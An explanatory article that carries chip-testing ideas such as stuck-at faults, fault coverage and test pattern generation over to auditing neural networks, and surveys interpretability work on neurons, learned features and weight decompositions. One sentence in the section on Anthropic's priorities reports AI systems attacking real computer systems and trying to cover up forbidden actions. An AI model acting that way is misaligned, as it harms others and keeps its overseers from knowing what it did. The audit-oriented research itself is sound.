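# Applying chip fault-coverage methods to neural network audits

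## How chips are tested for faults

Fault coverage measures how thoroughly a test checks a chip. Engineers list every fault that the circuit could have under some simple rule, choose inputs that would expose those faults, and report the share of the list that the inputs detect. Like a chip, a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is made of a very large number of small, nearly identical parts, and an auditor would like a similar figure for the share of those parts that have been checked. Whether the method can provide one depends on what it assumes about chips.

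### The design and the copy

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a factory prints transistors and the wires between them. The factory makes many copies of one design, and some are defective. Abraham (2020) points out in *Manufacturing Test*, a lecture at the University of Texas, that a speck of dust on the silicon is enough to ruin a chip. The yield (the share of good chips) is therefore always below 100%, so makers test every copy before they ship it.

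This manufacturing test checks whether the factory reproduced the design, not whether the design is correct. Engineers simulate the circuit's netlist, which is the list of its gates and connections, and record the outputs for a set of inputs. They then apply the same inputs to each physical chip and reject any chip whose outputs differ. Engineers check the design itself separately, through design verification (also called functional verification), and do most of this by simulation before the factory makes any chips. *Verification and Testing*, an MIT lecture (Krste, 2005), defines verification as determining whether the design correctly implements a specification, which was "hopefully" correct too.

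A design error is present in every copy of a chip, so a fatal logic bug has a defect rate of one million per million, according to Intel figures in Abraham's lecture. By the same figures, engineers find 98% of logic bugs before the design goes to the factory and 2% afterwards.

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, had a famous design error. Its division circuit looked up each digit of a quotient in a table of 2,048 entries, and some entries held 0 when they should have held 2. Ken Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, read the table off the silicon under a microscope and counted 16 wrong entries, of which five cause wrong answers and 11 have no effect. Only about one value in nine billion set off the error, but Intel replaced the chips at a cost of $475 million. Every chip matched its design, so a test that took its expected answers from that design would have passed them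 all. Professor Nicely, the number theorist who brought the bug to public attention, could instead compare the chips with his older computers, which gave the right value for 1/824,633,702,441 when three Pentiums did not.

### Defects, faults and the stuck-at model

A defect is a physical flaw in a manufactured chip, such as a broken wire, two wires that touch, or a pinhole in an insulating layer. Defects come in too many kinds to list, so engineers work with faults, which are simplified, countable stand-ins for defects. A fault model is the rule that defines which faults to count. According to the textbook *VLSI Test Principles and Architectures* (Wang, Wu and Wen, 2006), a good fault model should reflect how real defects behave and require little computation.

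The most widely used model, the stuck-at model, takes very little computation. As Hamdioui (2009) defines it in *Fault Modeling*, a lecture at Delft, only one signal line in the circuit is faulty, and it stays at 0 or 1 permanently, whatever the input. The fault can be at the input or the output of a gate (a small circuit that computes something like AND or OR).

If only one line can be faulty at a time, a circuit with n lines has 2n possible faults. If any number of lines could fail together, there would be 3ⁿ − 1, since each line could be stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or sound, and one of those combinations is the healthy circuit. For a hundred lines, that is 200 single faults, compared with roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷ faults when combinations are included. Engineers target only the single faults and miss little, because tests for these also catch about 99.6% of multiple faults, according to Hamdioui.

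With the list, they also don't have to try every input. Krste gives the example of a circuit with 25 inputs and 50 bits of internal memory, which has 2⁷⁵ possible cases. Testing them all at one microsecond each would take more than a billion years.

The stuck-at model includes little physics. In the Stanford lecture slides on stuck-at faults, "stuck at 1" means only that a line gives a logical 1 where the circuit applies a 0, not that a wire touches the power supply. Fritzemeier, Hawkins and Soden (1991), in *CMOS IC Fault Models, Physical Defect Coverage, and IDDQ Testing*, trace the idea to tests that Eldred devised in 1959 for circuits of diodes and vacuum tubes. A broken connection in the logic circuits of that era often behaved like a fixed value, but in CMOS, the transistor technology that replaced them, it mostly doesn't. At Sandia National Laboratories, where Fritzemeier and Soden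 worked, very few of the CMOS failures that engineers analysed behaved like stuck lines, and some chips with a disconnected gate input kept running at millions of cycles a second. Fritzemeier, Hawkins and Soden concluded that a chip that passes a test with full stuck-at coverage has no detectable stuck-at faults but may still have physical defects.

Engineers still use the stuck-at model despite its limits because inputs chosen to expose stuck-at faults also expose many other defects, and because they add other fault models to cover what it misses, such as signals that arrive late. How closely the coverage figure tracks the number of bad chips that reach customers is a disputed empirical question.

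### A worked example

Fault coverage has a one-line definition:

fault coverage = number of detected faults ÷ total number of faults on the list

For example, a circuit that computes y = (a AND b) OR c has five lines: the inputs a, b and c, the output d of the AND gate, and the final output y. Each line can be stuck at 0 or at 1, so the list has ten faults.

The test pattern abc = 110 (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0) detects the fault in which d is stuck at 0, because the faulty circuit's output differs from a sound circuit's. In a sound circuit, the AND gate gives d = 1, so y = 1. In the faulty circuit, d and c are both 0, so y = 0.

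Two things had to happen for that. The inputs had to excite the fault, which means making the faulty line take a wrong value: d should be 1 and is 0, and this requires a = b = 1. The error then had to propagate to an output where someone can see it. That requires c = 0, because c = 1 would hold y at 1 whatever the value of d. Wang and colleagues put both conditions into one equation. For a line d stuck at 0, the patterns that detect the fault are those that satisfy

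d · (y with d = 1 ⊕ y with d = 0) = 1

where the dot means AND and ⊕ is "exclusive or", which equals 1 when its two sides differ. Here y with d = 1 is 1, and y with d = 0 is c. The equation becomes ab · (1 ⊕ c) = 1, and 110 is its only solution among the eight possible patterns.

Four patterns are enough to cover the whole list:

| Pattern abc | Correct y | Faults newly detected | Coverage so far |
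|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | a, b, d and y stuck at 0 | 40% |
| 010 | 0 | a, c, d and y stuck at 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 0 | b stuck at 1 | 90% |
| 001 | 1 | c stuck at 0 | 100% |

The first two patterns detect most of the faults, and the last two add one fault each. No smaller set reaches 100% coverage, because only 110 detects input a stuck at 0, only 010 detects input a stuck at 1, and only 100 detects input b stuck at 1. All three set input c to 0, so a fourth pattern is needed to detect c stuck at 0. For a real chip, engineers get such a table from fault simulation, which runs a model of the circuit with a fault inserted to see which tests detect it. They use a search program to choose the patterns, a technique known as automatic test pattern generation (ATPG).

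The 80% in the table counts all ten faults separately, but some of them are equivalent. With a, b or d stuck at 0, the circuit computes y = c, so no test can tell those three faults apart. With c, d or y stuck at 1, the output is always 1. Engineers usually merge equivalent faults, which shortens this list from ten to six. The first two patterns detect four of the six, or 67%. Coverage can therefore differ for the same circuit and tests, so readers need to know which fault list a figure uses.

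Some lines are harder to test than others. Controllability is how easily an internal signal can be set from the inputs, and observability is how easily it can be seen from the outputs. L. H. Goldstein's SCOAP program, from 1979, scores each line for both, with higher scores for harder lines. In the example, setting the input a to 1 scores 1, while setting d to 1 scores 3, because two inputs must be set to 1 and the gate adds 1. For observability, y scores 0, d scores 2 and a scores 4.

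Real circuits can be much harder to test. Krste describes a watchdog circuit that raises an alarm if a certain signal has been absent for 24 hours. To check whether the alarm line is stuck at 0, a tester has to bring it to 1, which takes a day through the normal inputs. Designers can avoid such waits by building in test circuitry, such as scan chains, which give direct access to a chip's internal memory.

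Low observability is easier to overlook. One simple check is whether a set of tests switches every line from 0 to 1 and back. Krste gives this "toggle" measure some credit because it takes little computation, but it reveals little about the presence of faults unless someone can observe the switched values. In the example, the patterns 111 and 001 switch d on and off. Both have c = 1, so y stays at 1, and d could be stuck at either value without anyone noticing.

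### Faults that no input reveals

Some faults have no test. Consider y = a OR (a AND b), and let the output of the AND gate again be d. To excite d stuck at 0, a and b must both be 1. But a = 1 also feeds the OR gate directly and holds y at 1, so the error never reaches y. The equation above becomes ab · (1 ⊕ a) = 1, which would require a to be both 1 and 0. The fault is untestable, and it doesn't affect what the circuit computes, because y equals a with or without it.

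Untestable faults limit the coverage that tests can reach. Hamdioui counts fault sites by adding up the inputs, the gates and the branches where a wire splits. This circuit has six sites, since a splits in two, and so twelve faults. Four have no test: d stuck at 0, b stuck at either value, and a's branch into the AND gate stuck at 0. The best possible coverage is therefore eight out of twelve, or 67%. Wang and colleagues also define fault detection efficiency, which leaves undetectable faults out of the denominator, so tests that detect all eight would score 100%. Using this measure requires first proving which faults are undetectable, which is usually hard on a large circuit.

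An untestable fault is a sign of redundancy, meaning that the circuit contains something it could do without. This redundancy can be wasteful or deliberate. *Defect and Faults*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives the deliberate example of triple modular redundancy, in which three copies of a unit do the same work so that the system survives if one fails. A single failure is harder to detect from outside the system the better this scheme works.

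A tester also cannot ignore undetectable faults, because they can mask other faults. In the circuit above, the pattern a = 1, b = 0 detects a stuck-at-0 fault on the branch of a that enters the OR gate, because y should be 1 but comes out as 0. If b is also stuck at 1, which no test can detect on its own, the AND gate outputs 1 and the chip passes. Here the two faults cancel, and the output is correct for every input. In general, two such faults need not cancel, and according to the UMBC slides, even a complete set of tests may be insufficient when an undetectable fault is present.

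### Neural networks and their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Engineers choose the network's overall structure but not its individual weights, and no document records what each weight is for.

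The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. With inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 4, so the activation is 4. With inputs 1 and 2, the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers.

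Large language models use a design called the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of a long series of blocks computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Attention blocks move information from one token to another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately. One set of weights, followed by ReLU or a smoother variant, turns the stream into the activations of a hidden layer of neurons. A second set turns those activations into numbers that the layer adds to the stream. The model then converts the final stream into a score for every possible next token. Because each block adds to the stream rather than replacing it, an early block's contribution can reach the output by many routes.

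Researchers often remove a part of a network to find out what it does. In this method, called ablation, they replace the part's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, then run the network again and see what changes.

A neuron ablated to zero resembles a chip line stuck at 0, and an input on which the damaged and intact networks respond differently resembles a test pattern. If a ReLU neuron's activation is already zero on some input, ablating the neuron changes nothing, so that input does not excite the fault. The analogy is weaker in other respects because a chip line carries 0 or 1, while an activation can take a huge range of values. The list of possible faults therefore has no obvious limit, and a small shift in the output may or may not count as an error.

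The chip engineer also has a trusted design that gives the correct outputs. An auditor has the equivalent when a known-good copy of the network exists and the concern is damage to another copy. If the concern is that training produced the wrong behaviour, the audit is closer to design verification. The Pentium's flaw was in the design itself, so checking chips against that design could not reveal it. Either kind of audit needs a list of possible fault sites before it can report a percentage, and a trained network does not come with one. The auditor has to choose which parts correspond to the lines in a circuit: the weights, the neurons, or something larger that no wiring diagram marks.

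## Which parts of a neural network to count

The list of parts used to calculate a coverage figure should include everything that affects the output. It should also be fixed, so that two auditors of the same network count the same parts. Ideally, someone can also say what each part is supposed to do. A chip's lines meet all these conditions, because the netlist includes every line and the design determines what each one should do.

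An auditor who has a known-good copy of the network can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the copy, without knowing what it represents. If there is no such copy, the auditor has to know what a neuron should do before judging its behaviour wrong.

There are five plausible units:

| Unit | Complete? | Fixed? | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Almost never in ordinary networks |
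| Neurons | For MLP layers only | Yes | Disputed |
| Attention heads | For attention blocks only | Yes | Often not |
| Learned features | No | No | Often |
| Parameter components | Yes, with a remainder term | Not guaranteed, since training finds them | Often, in one small model |

### Weights, neurons and attention heads

Weights are the easiest parts to count, because the file that stores a network contains all of them. Determining what a single weight does is much harder. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 paper, compares ordinary "dense" transformers with weight-sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. The researchers had a language model try to explain when each weight matters, which worked for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models and almost none in the dense ones. In one sparse model, the weights of a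 neuron for speech verbs fell into five groups with separate functions, such as suppressing the neuron on mental verbs. The language models in general use are dense, so a list of their weights identifies where damage can occur but provides little other information.

A neuron is a bundle of weights. Most current language models use a gated design, in which each neuron computes

a = σ(g) · u, with g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

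Here x is the token's residual stream, w_gate and w_up are two lists of weights, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron then multiplies a third list, w_down, by its activation a and adds the result to the stream. If the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the stream in opposite directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore treats every neuron as two features, one per sign. An auditor who does the same doubles the denominator of the coverage figure without changing the network.

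Counting neurons also leaves out the attention blocks, each of which divides its work among several attention heads that run in parallel. Heads are as easy to list as neurons, but a single head can have several unrelated jobs, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how networks work inside. One job can also involve several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that the functional pieces of attention layers in a small language model typically spanned more than one head. An auditor who checks heads one at a time could miss a computation that several heads share.

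### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons stand for one recognisable thing, as early researchers hoped each would. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

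The leading explanation was the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

For example, two neurons can carry three features. Suppose the first feature produces the activations (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at 120° to each other. A later layer can test for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the results. If only the second feature is present, its own test gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The tests are less reliable when features coincide. If the first and second are both present, each scores only 0.5, so the scheme suits sparse features, which are rarely present. Neither neuron represents a single feature. The first neuron's activation,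 for instance, is −0.5 for both the second feature and the third.

If networks work like this, a list of all the neurons includes every component but does not identify the network's functions. Ablating one neuron slightly damages several features, and no single neuron corresponds to the feature an auditor might want to check.

Superposition isn't the only possible cause of neurons with several meanings. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that such neurons exist from superposition as an explanation for them. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron, which is either on or off. The model must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires only in A, the model gets A right and guesses among three answers the rest of the time. Its average loss, the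 error measure that training reduces, is then ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two answers, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. So training favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

### Learned features and the hope of listing them all

If neurons are the wrong parts, researchers need some way to find better ones. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first one's activations. It approximates the activations x as a sum

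x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and each f is the strength of that concept on the current input. The training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of f, so that most of them are zero on any one input. These directions are the learned features.

Bricken and colleagues wanted such a list because the number of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of a network, and they saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" so many states unless the network splits into independent components. Chip engineers want a fault model for much the same reason, and they make a similar simplification when they test single faults instead of every combination.

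A complete list of a model's features would also have supported an argument for safety that researchers called enumerative safety. An auditor would check every feature, find none that represented a behaviour such as deceiving the user, and conclude that the model couldn't do it. This would be a far stronger result than any number of tests in which the model behaved well. But the list would need to have no gaps, since the missing feature could be the dangerous one. The dangerous behaviour would also need to have its own feature rather than arise from an unusual combination of harmless ones.

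Sparse autoencoders haven't produced that list. The researcher chooses the number of features, and Bricken and colleagues split the same 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger autoencoder gives a better list. They moved features from large autoencoders into small ones and found some that the small ones had missed, so the small lists were incomplete. They also trained autoencoders on the feature directions of other autoencoders. Features from a large one were often combinations of features from a smaller one, so the large lists did not consist of basic parts.

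Two autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features, as the title of *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) indicates. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured something similar for transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. They repeated the training from a different random start and looked for features that recurred. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 9,800 (roughly 30%) had a strong match in the other run. In one with a million features, 22,000 (about 2%) did. Two auditors who each trained a large transcoder on the same network would have mostly different lists of features.

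Learned features also leave out part of what the network does. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's approximation usually makes a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is an extrapolation and is two years old, but any approximation leaves an error term, which an auditor could miss even after checking every feature on the list.

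### Components of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues get around this problem by splitting up the weights instead of the activations. They write each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term, or subcomponent, measures how much of one direction v is in its input and writes that amount of another direction u to its output. A remainder term makes up any difference, so the list is complete in the sense that its parts add up exactly to the original network.

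Many sums would satisfy that condition, so training searches for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. To check that the other subcomponents are unnecessary, an adversarial procedure looks for the combination of partial removals that most harms the output, and training penalises any harm it finds. This check is stricter than removing all the supposedly unnecessary subcomponents at once, because two removals can hide each other's effects, as two chip faults can.

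Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found the subcomponents about as interpretable as transcoder features and used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Their decomposition is the most promising candidate for a complete and meaningful list of parts, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the open model in one of the main neuron studies, is about 500 times larger than the model they decomposed. They also concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist in real networks.

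### The return to neurons in 2026

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover the early examples of polysemantic neurons and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had abandoned neurons by mistake. Neurons had looked hopeless to interpret in 2023, when Bricken and colleagues' median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability and a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* uses preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, to estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

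Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle in what neurons respond to to a gradual broadening from one initial idea during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A list of the neuron's inputs would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen this history. Counting a neuron's functions is also partly a matter of judgement. Cammarata says the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation can be and still count. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

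Three other studies from 2026 have more precise measurements. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many parts of Llama 3.1 8B are needed to make a verb agree with its subject. The model sees the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the researchers record how much higher it scores "are" than "is". They used four sentence templates, and for each one they chose the most influential neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. In the test, they set every neuron outside the chosen group to its average activation. The group's faithfulness is

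(score gap with only the group intact − gap with everything averaged) ÷ (gap in the full model − gap with everything averaged)

so a group that does the whole job scores 1. About 200 neurons came close to 1, and ablating those neurons alone removed nearly all of the effect. Autoencoder features needed groups of about the same size.

Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all its neurons are mixed together. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this mixing and got groups about 100 times smaller. The result removes one reason for preferring learned features, but the task is a narrow piece of grammar, so the result doesn't establish that every behaviour has such a small group.

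*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a whole model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on general text. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. The weakest neurons differ from token to token, and a neuron that is idle on one token may be essential on the next, so the result does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable.

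They then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one with far larger effects than the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also guided the writing of text that activates a given neuron more strongly than anything in a large corpus. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

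For an auditor, the main limitation is that all this works best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. A small average loss can also hide a serious fault. The Pentium's division error, for example, would hardly have affected an average over ordinary inputs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, and a technique called the J-lens translates that vector into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the Gospel writer John. The neuron makes the same contribution both times, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone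 and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure does not include neurons that do one job in one text and an unrelated job in another.

Whether the "John" neuron has one meaning depends on the definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 paper, lists five criteria in current use, including that a unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a single causal role and cannot be split further. The same neuron can meet one criterion and fail another. Much of the gap between the 2023 result of 0 out of 14 and the 2026 result of 90% may come from differences in criteria, models and cut-offs for weak activations.

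Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders provide some independent support for counting neurons. In the 32,000-feature transcoder, most of the features that recurred between runs (about 7,600 of 9,800) closely matched a single neuron. Across 13 transcoders, such features were a small fraction of all features but accounted for a large share of the activity in late layers, often more than half.

But the same study has evidence against counting neurons. Neurons were about as coherent as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably less coherent over their full range. They also missed fine detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 1,500 two-word phrases to see whether the best-matching unit for each one fired on it. Transcoder features did for 75.6% of the phrases, and neurons did for almost none.

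### More neurons in larger models, and untested text

The Goodfire sparsity figure comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the study held the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. The number rose in all four families of dense models (here, models without experts):

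| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

For an audit, the number of neurons in an explanation matters more than their share of the model, because someone has to check each one. An explanation that involves 286,000 neurons for a single token is sparse only relative to the model's 1.3 million neurons.

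inneratom-ai also points out that Tigges and colleagues left one part of their model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. Once the shared expert counts as well, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and not 7.8%. Ranking all the active neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. The Goodfire result survives in a weaker form, and the correction is a good illustration of how much a percentage depends on what is in its denominator.

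The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because they only receive the tokens it sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering program instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the explanation may not apply there.

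The choice of text is a further problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of what neurons do should hold up in novel situations, and that Goodfire's conclusions therefore depend on which prompts and documents it used. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, on "glitch" tokens that set off strange behaviour, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. It reports no results of its own, but the objection is serious for an audit because a neuron's second job may not appear in ordinary text, just as a chip fault stays hidden when no test input excites it.

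### Why Anthropic moved away from full decomposition

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced *Towards Monosemanticity*, spent years trying to decompose networks completely. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year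 earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These reasons make it less likely that labs will soon give auditors a finished list of meaningful parts, though they concern urgency and don't show that a full decomposition is impossible. Researchers investigating an incident start with a behaviour and look for the parts responsible, but an audit of every part must also include those that nobody has yet connected with any behaviour. The new priorities give researchers little reason to examine those parts.

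For now, an auditor who is looking for damage and has a good copy of the network can count weights, or neurons and attention heads together, and ignore the dispute about meaning. An auditor without a good copy could report the share of neurons that have a tested description, but would need to state the range of activations and the kinds of text on which the descriptions hold. That share would not cover the attention blocks.

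## Generating tests that reveal damaged neurons and weights

An auditor who has a good copy of a network, and can read the stored weights of the copy under test, can check every weight without test patterns by comparing the two files or their hashes (short codes that change if any bit of a file changes). Tests are useful when the auditor can't see the weights or can't trust the machine that uses them. A customer who uploads a model to a cloud provider can ask for its hash, but *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) points out that a dishonest provider could return the original's hash while serving a different model. A faulty chip can also hold the right weights but compute with them incorrectly. In both cases the auditor has to send inputs and compare the outputs with those of the good copy, as a chip tester does.

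### How the search works on a chip

An ATPG program for chips usually works on one fault at a time. Take the circuit y = (a AND b) OR (a AND c), where d is the output of the first AND gate and e the output of the second, and suppose d is stuck at 0. The search has four steps:

1. Excite the fault. A sound circuit must give d = 1, so a = 1 and b = 1.
2. Propagate the error. This requires e = 0, because e = 1 would hold y at 1.
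3. Justify the requirement, which means finding inputs that produce it. Either a = 0 or c = 0 would give e = 0.
4. Backtrack on conflict. If the program tries a = 0 first, it contradicts step 1, so it undoes that choice and tries c = 0. The test pattern is abc = 110.

If every choice ends in a conflict, the program has proved that the fault is untestable, like the AND gate's stuck-at-0 fault in the earlier circuit y = a OR (a AND b).

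In a large circuit, justifying one signal sets requirements on others, and the number of combinations to try can grow exponentially. Finding a test pattern is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed pattern quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly for every circuit. Even a fault at the output can be this hard to test for. If a circuit computes a logical formula and its output y is stuck at 0, a pattern detects the fault exactly when it makes y = 1, so finding the pattern means finding values that make the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem.

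Finding tests for most faults in real circuits is much easier than the worst case. *DEFT* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports that two search algorithms from the early 1980s, PODEM and FAN, have dominated industrial use. But in an arithmetic unit of NVDLA, an open design for an AI chip, the last, hard-to-test 1% of faults took up 71.8% of the test patterns.

### Replacing the search with gradients

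A gradient gives the direction of change in a set of numbers that raises a score fastest. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, while test generation keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients to adjust the input until the undamaged and damaged networks produce different outputs.

Searching for a test by gradually adjusting the inputs requires a score that varies smoothly, which chips don't naturally provide because their signals are either 0 or 1. Li and colleagues therefore treat each input bit as a number between 0 and 1, but they show that the resulting score can mislead the search. In the circuit y = a OR (a AND b), no test can detect the AND gate's output being stuck at 0, because a would have to be 1 to excite the fault and 0 to propagate it. The smooth score for this fault is ab(1 − a), where ab measures excitation and 1 − a measures propagation, and it still reaches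 0.25 when b = 1 and a = 0.5. Their program therefore also rounds the inputs to zeros and ones and checks whether the rounded pattern detects the fault. Almost no rounded pattern does early in the search, so the program starts with the smooth score and gradually gives more weight to the rounded check. It needed 27.3% fewer patterns on average than a leading commercial tool.

Gradients work better on an image classifier, because pixel brightness and activations already vary almost continuously. For example, suppose a network has one ReLU neuron, h = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1), and chooses between class A, whose score is h, and class B, whose score is always 2. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a damaged copy of the network, the neuron is stuck at 0.

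| Input (x₁, x₂) | h in sound network | Probability of A, sound | Probability of A, damaged | Squared distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.16 | Changes from A to B |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | Stays B |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 | Stays B |

The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two networks' probabilities for each class. It combines excitation and propagation in one number, because it is zero if either fails. At (1, 0), the gradient points towards larger x₁ and smaller x₂. Following it raises h above 2, where the sound network switches to A and the damaged one doesn't.

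A gradient search starting from (1, 2) has no gradient to follow, since the two networks behave identically on all nearby inputs. Gradient search can therefore miss a testable fault, so its failure doesn't prove that a fault is untestable, whereas a chip search that exhausts all possibilities without finding a test does.

### Stuck neurons

*Automatic Test Pattern Generation and Compaction for Deep Neural Networks* (Moussa, Hefenbrock and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes). The classifiers were an MLP with three hidden layers of 20 neurons and a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image.

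Their fault model fixes a neuron's output at a value v, whatever the input. They choose v from the range of the neuron's activation function, such as 0 for a sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1, or 6 for ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. For a filter, they fix the entire output. They reason that damage to a neuron's weights or arithmetic matters only if it changes the neuron's output, so faults at the output can represent all the others. But a slightly damaged weight causes a much smaller error than a stuck output, so a test pattern that reveals the stuck neuron may miss the damaged weight.

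For each fault f, they search for the input

x* = argmax ‖softmax(Net(x)) − softmax(Net_f(x))‖²

where Net is the sound network, Net_f is the one with the fault, and the double bars with the square stand for the squared distance in the table above. A fault counts as detected if the most probable label changes. In one case, the sound network labelled the generated image 8 and the network with neuron 7 stuck labelled it 3.

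They compared the generated patterns with random images and with adversarial images, which are ordinary images nudged in the direction that most increases the network's error:

| Network and fault | Random images | Adversarial images | Generated patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one neuron stuck at 0 | 15% | 20% | 95% |
| MLP, 10% stuck at 0 | 20% | 20% | 90% |
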